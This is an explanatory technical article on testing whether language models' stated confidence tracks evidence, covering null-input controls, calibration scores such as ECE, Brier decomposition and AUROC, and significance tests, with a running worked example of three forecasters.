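# Calibration tests and null-input controls for language models: does stated confidence track evidence?

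## What does it mean for a model's confidence to track evidence?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It can also attach a number to an answer, such as "90% sure", and people or software may act on that number. Researchers test these numbers in two main ways. A calibration test compares them with how often the answers are right. A null-input control removes the evidence a question depends on and checks whether the number falls as far as it should.

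Suppose a doctor asks a model what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, but the upload fails without an error message and the model receives only the question. The model should say that there is no image, but *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models usually describe one anyway, with no sign of doubt. A confidence number could warn the doctor, but only if it is lower than it would have been with the X-ray attached. How much lower it should be depends on how often the model can answer correctly from the question alone, which is more often than one might guess.

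### How researchers obtain a confidence number

Confidence here means an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct. The most direct way to get this estimate is to prompt the model for both an answer and a probability. Most papers call the result verbalized confidence; stated confidence is a plainer name. This method works for almost any task, and it produces the only kind of confidence estimate that an ordinary user sees.

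Researchers can also measure confidence from token probabilities, without asking the model to state it. At each step the model assigns a probability to every word fragment, or token, that could come next, and researchers can look up the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers then score low merely because they are long, so many studies take the geometric mean instead. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. In a common variant, researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

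A slower method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and count how often the answers agree. If 12 of 16 answers mean the same thing, that answer gets a confidence of 75%. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that this method assumes the spread of the sampled answers matches the model's uncertainty about the facts. The two may not match, and a model can repeat the same mistake in all 16 answers.

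A model's measured confidence depends heavily on the method used to measure it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five models on four sets of questions and changed only the text in front of each answer when they read its token probabilities. Average token-probability confidence went from 0.149 to 0.732. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and the "True" or "False" method on 50 hard science questions. Agreement was slightly better at predicting which answers were right, but with so few questions the differences could easily be noise. Because a model can do well on one signal and badly on another, the claim that it "is well calibrated" is close to meaningless unless the signal is named. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, ask every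 study to state which signal it tests.

### Calibration, discrimination and evidence sensitivity

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Evidence sensitivity is how much confidence changes when someone strengthens, weakens or removes the evidence for an answer. A calibrated model may not discriminate well or respond to evidence, as an invented example shows.

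Suppose a model answers 100 questions. For 50 of them, it receives the evidence it needs and answers 45 correctly. For the other 50, the testers remove the evidence, and the model answers 15 correctly. Three forecasters, A, B and C, each assign a confidence to every answer.

| Forecaster | With the evidence (45 of 50 right) | Without the evidence (15 of 50 right) | Average (60 of 100 right) |
|---|---|---|---|
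| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 99% | 80% | 89.5% |

A gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, and no evidence sensitivity, because its confidence would stay at 60% if an upload failed. Its confidence is 30 points too low on the questions with evidence and 30 points too high on the others, and the two errors cancel. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same constant 60% to separate calibration from discrimination, and Matta and colleagues show that a constant set at the model's overall accuracy always has a calibration error of zero.

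A's calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If 80 of the 100 questions came with their evidence, and accuracy with and without it stayed the same, 78 answers would be right and A's 60% would be 18 points too low. B would still be calibrated. Matta and colleagues note that calibration holds only relative to some set of questions and can fail badly on parts of it. Their extreme case is the subset of questions that the model gets wrong, where any confidence above zero is too high. That case is a little unfair, since nobody can pick out the wrong answers in advance. But one can often tell in advance whether the evidence is there, so it is reasonable to demand calibration separately with and without it, a test that B passes and A fails.

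C ranks the answers exactly as B does, so the two have equal discrimination. But C is overconfident, with average confidence 29.5 points above its accuracy. Its confidence responds to the evidence, but far too weakly. Removing the evidence lowers C's confidence by 19 points and its accuracy by 60.

A user who discards every answer with a confidence below 50% would keep 50 of B's answers, 5 of them wrong, and lose 15 right ones. The same user would keep all of C's answers, including 40 wrong ones. Someone who had studied C's record could set the threshold at 90% and do as well as with B. No threshold would help with A. Even with a model whose discrimination is fairly good, such filtering loses many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with discrimination typical of published results, and found that cutting the errors to 5% meant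 discarding 52% of the right answers.

In this example, all of the discrimination comes from the evidence. Real question sets also mix easy and hard questions, so a model could rank its answers well just by giving low confidence on hard topics, whether or not it has seen the evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* that a score that predicts correctness may still draw on information unrelated to the task. Researchers therefore have to test evidence sensitivity by asking the same question with different amounts of evidence.

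Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, do this and give the property an exact target. For each question and each selection of evidence, they have the model answer ten times and record the share of correct answers. Confidence should match that success rate, and when the evidence changes, confidence should change by as much as the success rate does. They prove that the average squared gap between confidence and success splits into two parts. One part comes from getting a question's average confidence wrong. The other comes from getting the changes wrong, and for a question with just two evidence states it works out as

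(change in confidence − change in success)² ÷ 4.

Suppose the two halves of the example are the same 50 questions, each with a success rate of 0.9 with the evidence and 0.3 without it. B has no error. A gets every question's average right, so all of its error, 0.6² ÷ 4 = 0.09, comes from not changing its confidence with the evidence. C has an error of 0.087 from its inflated average and 0.042 from its weak response to the evidence. A therefore follows the evidence less well than C, even though its total error is smaller, and ordinary calibration does not reveal this. Li and colleagues show that, in general, a forecaster who gives every version of a question that question's average success rate is calibrated but ignores the evidence completely.

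More text also doesn't always mean more evidence. One question in Li and colleagues' study was who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. Answering it takes three facts: that the religion is Islam, that the first convert was Ali, and whom Ali appointed. For chained questions of this type, they gave a model only the first two supporting paragraphs. They measured its confidence before it gave any answer, as the probability that it would choose to answer immediately instead of seeking more information. Confidence averaged 0.71, but the success rate was 0.06 because the first two paragraphs are almost useless without the last.

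### Negative controls and null inputs

Experimental scientists have long tested their methods with negative controls, in which they leave out or neutralize the key ingredient. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that if an effect still appears, something else must be producing it. In *Characterization using ultra-deep sequencing of the intra-host distribution of the mutations*, a study of antibiotic resistance in a stomach bacterium, the control was a blank of buffer and enzyme that went through the same extraction, amplification and sequencing steps as the other samples. Bacterial DNA in the blank would have pointed to contamination.

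The same logic applies to observational data. Smoking is associated with suicide, and the link could be causal. *Causal inference with observational data* points out that smoking is just as strongly associated with homicide, which it does not plausibly cause. This makes the causal explanation for suicide look weaker too.

A null input is one from which the experimenter has removed the evidence needed to answer, or replaced it with noise. It may be a question about a missing image, an empty passage, or a question that nobody could answer from the information supplied. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, made null inputs by shuffling each column of a data table separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. A null-input control compares the model's behaviour on null inputs with its behaviour on real ones.

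Both sides of the comparison are necessary. A model that put 30% on everything would look perfect on the half of the example without evidence but would be 60 points too low on the other half. Laboratories therefore add a positive control, a condition in which the effect should appear. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from building a protective film. The film should grow normally with no compound and not at all with an antibiotic of known strength. If either control gives a different result, the results for the new compounds are suspect.

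### What confidence a null input should get

Hunter and colleagues also note that "no effect" is not always zero. For a ratio of two blood pressure readings, it is 1. Similarly, confidence on a null input should equal the accuracy attainable without the evidence, which need not be zero or one divided by the number of answer options.

In the running example, that accuracy is 30%. If each question had four options, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a forecaster who stated 25% confidence would be 5 points too low. Real gaps can be much larger. Asadi and colleagues gave three models 2,000 five-option medical questions without the accompanying images. Random guessing would get about 400 right, but the models got 758, 877 and 984. Their average confidence should therefore have been between 38% and 49%, depending on the model, and a model that stated 20% would have been badly underconfident.

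A model can beat chance without seeing the evidence. It can guess a common disease, recall a test question that leaked into its training data, or use clues in the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports surprisingly high accuracy from models that saw only the options, in some cases because the model inferred the missing question from them and then solved it. Free-text questions lack these options, and the right confidence without the evidence may well be close to zero.

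How far a model's confidence should drop when evidence is removed depends on how much that evidence improves accuracy, which varies widely. Across the ten subject areas in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), seeing the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. In the area with the 1.2-point gain, confidence should hardly change when the image is removed. Steady confidence on a null input therefore can't be interpreted without measuring how much the evidence improves accuracy.

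Models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes questions whose answers the models have no way to know, and on these they tended to state 25% confidence even when they were right far more often. This is still miscalibration, though it is better than confidently making up an answer.

The wording of the prompt can change a model's accuracy, so accuracy and confidence have to be measured with the same prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told one of the models that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left the image out without saying so. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result, and here the sensible choice is the model's own measured accuracy on the null inputs.

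Calibration requires a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, but it leaves open whether the model should have answered at all. A model that names fractures without seeing an X-ray is calibrated if it states 44% confidence and is right 44% of the time, but a doctor would much rather be told that the X-ray had failed to upload.

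## How is calibration scored?

Calibration scores use only two numbers for each answer: its confidence, c, and its outcome, y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model can do well on one score and badly on another, so a paper that reports only one score can mislead readers.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The simplest check is to sort forecasts into bins of similar confidence and count how often the forecasts in each bin came true. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that does this for 123 rain forecasts. Fifteen of them put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of those, or 53% of the time.

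A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. In the running example, B has points at 90% and 30%, both on the diagonal. C's points are below it, at 99% confidence with 90% accuracy and 80% confidence with 30% accuracy.

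Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, where each bin counts in proportion to its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

C is 9 points off on half of its answers and 50 points off on the other half, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.295. A and B both have an ECE of 0.

ECE measures only whether average confidence matches average accuracy in each bin. A gets a perfect score because its opposite errors fall in the same bin and cancel out. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a little-used remedy called a grouping diagram, which splits each bin into two groups whose accuracies differ as much as possible. Splitting A's only bin by whether the evidence was present would show one group at 90% accuracy and the other at 30%.

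ECE also hides the direction of the error. The signed calibration gap supplies it:

signed gap = average confidence − average accuracy

C's gap is +0.295, which means overconfidence. (Lane's version subtracts in the opposite order, so the sign flips.) The choice of bins doesn't affect this number, because the signed gaps of the bins always add up to the same total. But opposite errors cancel, even at very different confidence levels. A forecaster that swapped B's two numbers, stating 30% with the evidence and 90% without it, would have a signed gap of 0 and an ECE of 0.6.

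### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. A scores 0.24, B scores 0.15 and C scores about 0.279, where lower is better. Brier's original 1950 version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these values, so scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

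Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the forecaster reports c. The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when c = p. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, an honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and a report of 100% has 0.30.

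Some reasonable-looking scores reward exaggerated confidence. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A model that is right 70% of the time would get an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% confidence, but only 0.30 for stating 100%. This matters even when a model isn't optimizing its score, because developers tend to keep the prompts and settings that score best.

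Logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. But one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes it infinite, and Lane warns that a few mislabelled test questions could therefore dominate the result. The Brier penalty for an answer, by contrast, is at most 1.

### Splitting the Brier score

A poor Brier score can come from bad calibration, from poor discrimination or from questions whose outcomes are hard to predict. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the three, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies his method to language models' self-assessments.

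*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Take all the answers that share a confidence p, and let q be their accuracy. Their average squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is the calibration error of that group. The second is the unpredictability left inside it, and its average over all groups equals the unpredictability of the whole set minus the spread of the groups' accuracies. With a for overall accuracy, this gives

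Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- calibration is the average of (p − q)²
- resolution is the average of (q − a)²
- uncertainty is a(1 − a).

Calibration here measures error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well a forecaster sorts answers into groups with different accuracies, so higher is better. All three forecasters rate the same answers, so they have the same uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. B and C split the answers into groups with 90% and 30% accuracy, each 30 points from the average, which gives them a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09, compared with 0 for A.

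C's penalty for miscalibration is 0.129, which is more than it gains from resolution, so it scores worse than A even though its stated confidence is far more informative. Splitting the score shows that the problem is fixable, because relabelling C's 99% as 90% and its 80% as 30% would turn it into B.

Judging a method by calibration alone can lead to bad choices. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for correcting the confidence of image classifiers that earlier researchers had recommended because of its low calibration error. On a test with 100 types of image, averaged over seven models, the method cut the calibration term from 0.039 to 0.003 (in hundredths), but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled.

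The split needs answers that share a confidence value. Lane points out that if every answer has its own value, resolution and uncertainty cancel, and the calibration term equals the whole Brier score. Such answers have to be grouped into bins first.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

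AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ × P(c₊ = c₋),

where c₊ is the confidence of the right answer and c₋ that of the wrong one. B has 60 right and 40 wrong answers, which make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 of them and ties in 750, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375) ÷ 2,400 = 0.8125. Ties matter a great deal when models state round numbers. Without the half credit, B would get only 0.656.

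C also scores 0.8125, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A forecaster that gave 51% wherever B gives 90%, and 50% wherever B gives 30%, would get the same score, though its numbers would be nearly useless to anyone who took them at face value. A's AUROC is 0.5 because all of its pairs tie.

| Forecaster | ECE | Signed gap | Brier score | Calibration | Resolution | AUROC |
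|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.8125 |
| C | 0.295 | +0.295 | 0.279 | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.8125 |

### What counts as a good Brier score?

A Brier score means little without a baseline. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 on any set of questions. One who guesses at random among four options, and states 25% each time, gets 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. More generally, a forecaster who has accuracy a and always states a as their confidence gets a(1 − a), which is the uncertainty term alone.

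The random guesser therefore scores better than A, even though A is right 60% of the time and the guesser only 25%. Outcomes are hardest to predict when accuracy is near 50%, and a forecaster that is nearly always wrong gets an excellent score if it states very low confidence. One way to adjust for this is the skill score, 1 − Brier ÷ a(1 − a), where a is accuracy. It is 0 for a forecaster that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. A gets 0, B gets 0.375 and C gets −0.16.

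Among models that state high confidence, higher accuracy instead improves the score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q), which falls as accuracy rises whenever q is above 50%. Take two models that always say 90%, one right 60% of the time and the other 85%. Their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.13, and their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.05. The second model's 90% is closer to the truth for a user, but only because its answers are better. Neither model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

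In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, Yang and colleagues found that larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in ECE (a correlation of −0.67). They propose several ways to remove the effect. One compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Another gives less weight to the more accurate model's right answers, and more to its wrong ones, until the two models' accuracies match. When they compared small and large models, such adjustments reversed up to 53% of the rankings.

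These adjustments can't replace the ordinary scores, because they can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If someone reweighted B's answers to bring its accuracy down from 60% to 40%, the answers it gave at 90% confidence would be right 80% of the time and those at 30% only 16%. B's ECE would be 0.125, even though its answers and stated confidence hadn't changed. A reversal shows that accuracy was driving the original ranking, but it doesn't prove that the other model is better calibrated.

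### The binning problem

A, B and C use one or two values each, so every value can have its own bin. Token-probability confidence rarely repeats a value exactly, so researchers have to decide which values are close enough to group. They usually choose 10, 15 or 20 bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of answers.

The choice of bins affects the result. If each rain forecast from 1920 is treated as the midpoint of its bin, the ECE is about 0.049 with either ten or five bins. With two bins it is 0.032, because some overestimates and underestimates cancel. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) scores one model's confidences under five binning rules and gets values from 0.133 to 0.156. The original confidences scored worse than two corrected versions under every rule, so large differences can remain under different binning rules, though small ones may not.

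With too many bins, each bin holds few answers, and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy inflate ECE. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate this error for squared ECE, which averages the squared gaps instead of the absolute ones. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected squared ECE with K bins and n answers is about K/(6n), when it should be 0. With ten bins and 100 answers that is 0.017, equivalent to a 13-point gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin. ECE also tends to shrink as the test set grows, so values from tests of different sizes aren't comparable.

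With too few bins, errors in opposite directions fall into the same bin and cancel. Chatterjee and Barber construct a forecaster that is always 20 points off, but whose error switches between too high and too low 50 times across its range. Its squared ECE is 0.04, but ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of that, however many answers are scored.

No method of estimating ECE from a finite test works for every model. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier proof of this, which compares two cases. In the first, a model's confidences are all very close to 50%, no two are identical, and each answer has the stated chance of being right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. In the second, the questions come from a fixed, enormous list, and each has its own slightly different confidence near 50% and an outcome that never changes. The exact confidence therefore determines the outcome, so 50% is always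 wrong by 50 points and the squared ECE is about 0.25. A test that samples a tiny part of the list will almost never draw the same question twice, so its data look the same in both cases. Any estimate must then be off by about 0.125 or more in one of them. A larger test doesn't help, because the list can always be made larger too.

Every estimate of ECE for continuous confidences depends on some assumption about how accuracy varies between nearby confidence levels. Nobody expects answers at 50.01% to be always right and those at 50.02% always wrong, but ruling that out is still an assumption. Stated confidences limited to a few round numbers avoid this problem because many answers can share each number.

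### Smoothing and ranking

Smoothed versions of ECE assume that accuracy changes gradually with confidence. SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces the bins with a weighted average that gives the most weight to the nearest confidences, so a tiny change in confidence no longer moves an answer into a different bin. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that SmoothECE's diagram leaves out sharpness, which is roughly what resolution measures, and that this makes some correction methods hard to compare.

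*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead adds random noise to the model's raw scores and measures the ECE of the resulting model, which can be estimated reliably with a large enough test. The amount of noise is still a choice, much like the number of bins. Resin uses isotonic regression, which needs no such setting. It assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, fits the best curve under that assumption, and uses the flat stretches of the curve as bins.

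Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, also has nothing to tune. It sorts the n answers by confidence and multiplies the error of each answer by the error of the next:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to n − 1

C's answers without the evidence show why this works. They have 80% confidence and 30% accuracy, so each error is either +0.2 or −0.8, and the average error is −0.5. The squares of single errors average 0.46, which combines miscalibration with the random variation in individual answers. The product of two independent errors averages (−0.5)² = 0.25, the squared calibration gap, because the random variation in one answer is unrelated to that in the other. Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same confidence, so they can be treated as two draws at the same confidence.

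On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE and is zero only for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, so it can also be used in a significance test. It can still be too low if the calibration error varies sharply between neighbouring values. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four models that judge whether product reviews are positive, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. It came closer than binned estimates to a reference value from 50,000 reviews, though that reference was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and poorly for the other two.

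Stated confidences often tie, which makes the order of the tied answers arbitrary, so Chatterjee and Barber average over all possible orders. With this averaging, C's rankECE is 0.124, close to the calibration term of 0.129 in its Brier score. A and B get −0.002 and −0.003, because an estimate from a finite sample can fall slightly below zero.

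## How can a test tell a real calibration error from chance?

A calibrated forecaster's answers at 60% are right 60% of the time in the long run, but the share that are right in any one test set varies by chance. If each of 100 answers has a 60% chance of being right, exactly 60 will be right only 8% of the time. On average, the number differs from 60 by about four, so a calibrated forecaster that always says 60% has an average ECE of 0.039. For a calibrated forecaster with B's mix of 90% and 30%, the average is 0.042. These averages are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so with 10,000 answers they would be about 0.004.

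The size of the chance error also depends on which confidences the model gives. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a test set of one item. A model that is always right and always 100% sure gets an ECE of 0, while a model that always says 50% and is right half the time gets 0.5, whether its answer to that item is right or wrong. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so a difference in ECE between two models can be due to chance alone.

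### Testing a single stated value

A significance test starts by assuming a null hypothesis, here that the model is perfectly calibrated. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, so they wrongly reject about 5% of perfectly calibrated models.

Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 answers, and 50 are right. If the model is calibrated, its accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049. The observed accuracy is 2.04 standard deviations below 60%, and the normal approximation gives p ≈ 0.04. If 10 out of 20 answers are right, the gap is still 10 points, but the standard deviation is 0.11 and p ≈ 0.36.

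The normal approximation is rough for small samples. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities of every result at least as far from 60% as the observed one gives a p-value of 0.052 for the larger test and 0.49 for the smaller one. The larger test's p-value is below 0.05 with the approximation and above it with the exact calculation, which is a good reason not to treat 0.05 as a sharp cutoff.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real error. If a model states 60% confidence but its true accuracy is 50%, the normal test will detect the error only 54% of the time with 100 answers and 13% of the time with 20. Reaching 80% power takes about 190 answers for a 10-point gap and about 760 for a 5-point gap. A high p-value from a small test is therefore weak evidence that the model is calibrated. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that failing to reject calibration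 is not the same as accepting it.

### Consistency resampling

With many different confidences there is no simple formula for how large ECE gets by chance, but a computer can simulate it. Bröcker and Smith proposed a method called consistency resampling in 2007 for drawing error bars on reliability diagrams, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues use it to test calibration. In its simplest form it goes like this:

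1. Compute the ECE of the real answers.
2. Keep every confidence, but draw a new outcome for each answer. An answer at 80% counts as right with a probability of 80%.
3. Compute the ECE of the simulated outcomes, with the same bins.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, say 999.
5. Take all 1,000 values, including the real one. The share that are at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

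The simulated outcomes are ones we could expect if the same confidences were perfectly calibrated. For C, the simulated ECEs average about 0.028, while the actual ECE is 0.295. No realistic number of simulations would produce an ECE that large, so p is 0.001, the lowest value 999 simulations allow. A and B have an ECE of 0, which every simulation equals or exceeds, so their p-value is 1. The same steps work for any calibration score.

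Vaicenavicius and colleagues also redraw the confidences. Before drawing the outcomes, they pick a new set of predictions at random from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, to imitate a fresh sample of questions. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, tried this method on 10,000 data sets simulated from a calibrated model, each with 250 predictions that spread probability over ten classes. With the standard ECE, the method rejected calibration more often than the chosen error rate allowed, and it became less reliable as the number of classes grew. A likely reason is that the redrawn predictions contain duplicates, so they fill fewer bins than the real predictions do, which makes the simulated ECEs too small.

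Redrawing only the outcomes avoids the problem. Lee and colleagues point out that if the model is calibrated, its real score is one more draw from the same distribution as the simulated scores. With 19 simulations, the real score will therefore be the largest of the 20 exactly 5% of the time, ties aside, however small the test set is. They have no such guarantee for the version that also redraws the confidences, though in their own simulations, which used a different score, both versions had false alarm rates close to 5%. For a language model that gives one confidence per answer, there is little reason to redraw the confidences.

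### Kernel tests, T-Cal and rankECE

Newer tests replace ECE with a score that averages zero for a calibrated model. Like the rankECE measure, they all multiply the errors (y − c) of two answers at a time, but they differ in which pairs they use.

Widmann and colleagues use all pairs, and give more weight to those with similar confidences. When outcomes are simply right or wrong, their score is the average over all pairs of

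(yᵢ − cᵢ)(yⱼ − cⱼ) × k(cᵢ, cⱼ),

where k is a kernel, a function that measures similarity. In their experiments it falls off exponentially with the distance between two predictions, at a rate set by the typical distance in the data. A kernel needs no bins, which is a great advantage when a model spreads its probability over many classes and the number of possible bins explodes.

Widmann and colleagues derive two kinds of p-value. One is an upper bound that holds for any sample size and any model, but it is so loose that tests based on it detected little miscalibration. The other relies on approximations for large samples. With 250 predictions, tests using these approximations wrongly rejected the calibrated model at close to the chosen error rate and were good at detecting two miscalibrated models.

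T-Cal, the test by Lee and colleagues, uses pairs of answers within the same bin. It takes the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin and subtracts the part that comes from random variation in single answers. For the model that got 50 of 100 answers right at 60% confidence, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.0026, which leaves 0.0074. Without the correction, a miscalibrated forecaster can have a binned score that is, on average, no higher than that of a perfectly calibrated one, as Lee and colleagues show with a constructed example.

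To avoid relying on one choice of bins, T-Cal repeats the calculation with 2, 4, 8 and more bins. It rejects calibration if any score is too large, but applies a stricter threshold to each because multiple tests raise the chance of a false alarm.

Trying several bin counts makes the test slightly less sensitive, but Lee and colleagues prove that otherwise no test can do much better in the worst case. If the calibration error changes at a limited rate as confidence changes, the smallest error that a test can reliably detect shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of answers. Halving it takes almost six times as many answers. If the error can switch direction arbitrarily fast, then for any test with a 5% false alarm rate and any number of answers, there are models with a calibration error of 0.1 that the test will miss about 95% of the time.

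The rankECE test uses only neighbours in the list sorted by confidence. Chatterjee and Barber give a threshold that is valid for any test of at least four answers. If α is the accepted rate of false alarms, the test rejects calibration when rankECE is greater than

2√(σ² × ln(2/α) ÷ n) + 2 ln(2/α) ÷ (3n),

where σ² = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)cᵢ₊₁(1 − cᵢ₊₁), summed over neighbouring pairs. The quantity c(1 − c) is the variance of an outcome with probability c, so confidences near 50% raise the threshold. With α = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.116 for A, 0.086 for B and 0.068 for C. C's rankECE of 0.124 is above its threshold, while A and B, with values just below zero, are nowhere near theirs.

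This guarantee reduces the test's power to detect real calibration errors. Chatterjee and Barber also derive a large-sample version, whose threshold for A would be only 0.039. In their simulations, both versions controlled false alarms, even with 100 answers. The large-sample version was about as powerful as the better kernel tests, while the guaranteed version was closer to the weaker ones. Both were much faster than the kernel tests. With 500 answers, the large-sample version took 0.025 milliseconds and the slowest kernel tests took 60 milliseconds.

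### Testing whether confidence is related to correctness

The null hypothesis in all of these tests is that the model is calibrated. A passes them with the best possible result, even though its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Detecting this problem requires a test whose null hypothesis is that confidence is unrelated to correctness.

The simplest such test randomly reassigns the same confidences among the answers, leaves each answer's outcome unchanged, and recomputes AUROC. This shuffling breaks any link between confidence and correctness but preserves the model's accuracy and all ties among its confidences. Repeating it many times shows how high AUROC can get by chance. The p-value is the share of AUROC values, again including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one.

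After a shuffle, B's 50 answers at 90% would include 30 right ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. In fact they include 45, and the probability of getting that many by luck is less than one in a billion. C orders the answers in the same way, so it gets the same result. A has nothing to show, because shuffling 100 identical numbers changes nothing. Its AUROC is 0.5 every time. With 999 simulations for one test and 999 shuffles for the other, the p-values are:

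| Forecaster | Null hypothesis: the model is calibrated | Null hypothesis: confidence is unrelated to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A high p-value is therefore good in one column and bad in the other, and only B has the desired pattern.

A low p-value in the shuffling test only shows that some relationship exists between confidence and correctness. With 10,000 answers, 60% of them right, an AUROC of 0.52 would be more than three standard deviations above 0.5, but still almost useless for filtering out wrong answers. The relationship may also come from differences between easy and hard topics. Researchers can rule this out by shuffling only within each topic.

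### Round numbers

Language models tend to state round numbers such as 90% and 95%, so the simplest test checks each stated value separately. For models with a limited set of confidence values, Lee and colleagues run an exact binomial test on each value and divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of values (the Bonferroni correction). C uses two values, so the threshold for each is 0.025. At 99%, C gets five of 50 answers wrong, while a calibrated forecaster would average 0.5 wrong, and p is about 0.00015. A 9-point gap near 60% would be much harder to detect with only 50 answers.

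Ties in stated confidence weaken the rankECE test. If researchers put tied answers in a random order, the test uses only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 answers. The large-sample version needs nearly 4,000 answers to detect, with 80% power, that answers given 60% confidence are correct only 50% of the time. Testing the stated 60% directly takes about 190. Averaging rankECE over all possible orders includes the missing pairs, but the published thresholds are still set for the noise of a single order. Redrawing the outcomes, as in consistency resampling, gives a threshold that fits the averaged score.

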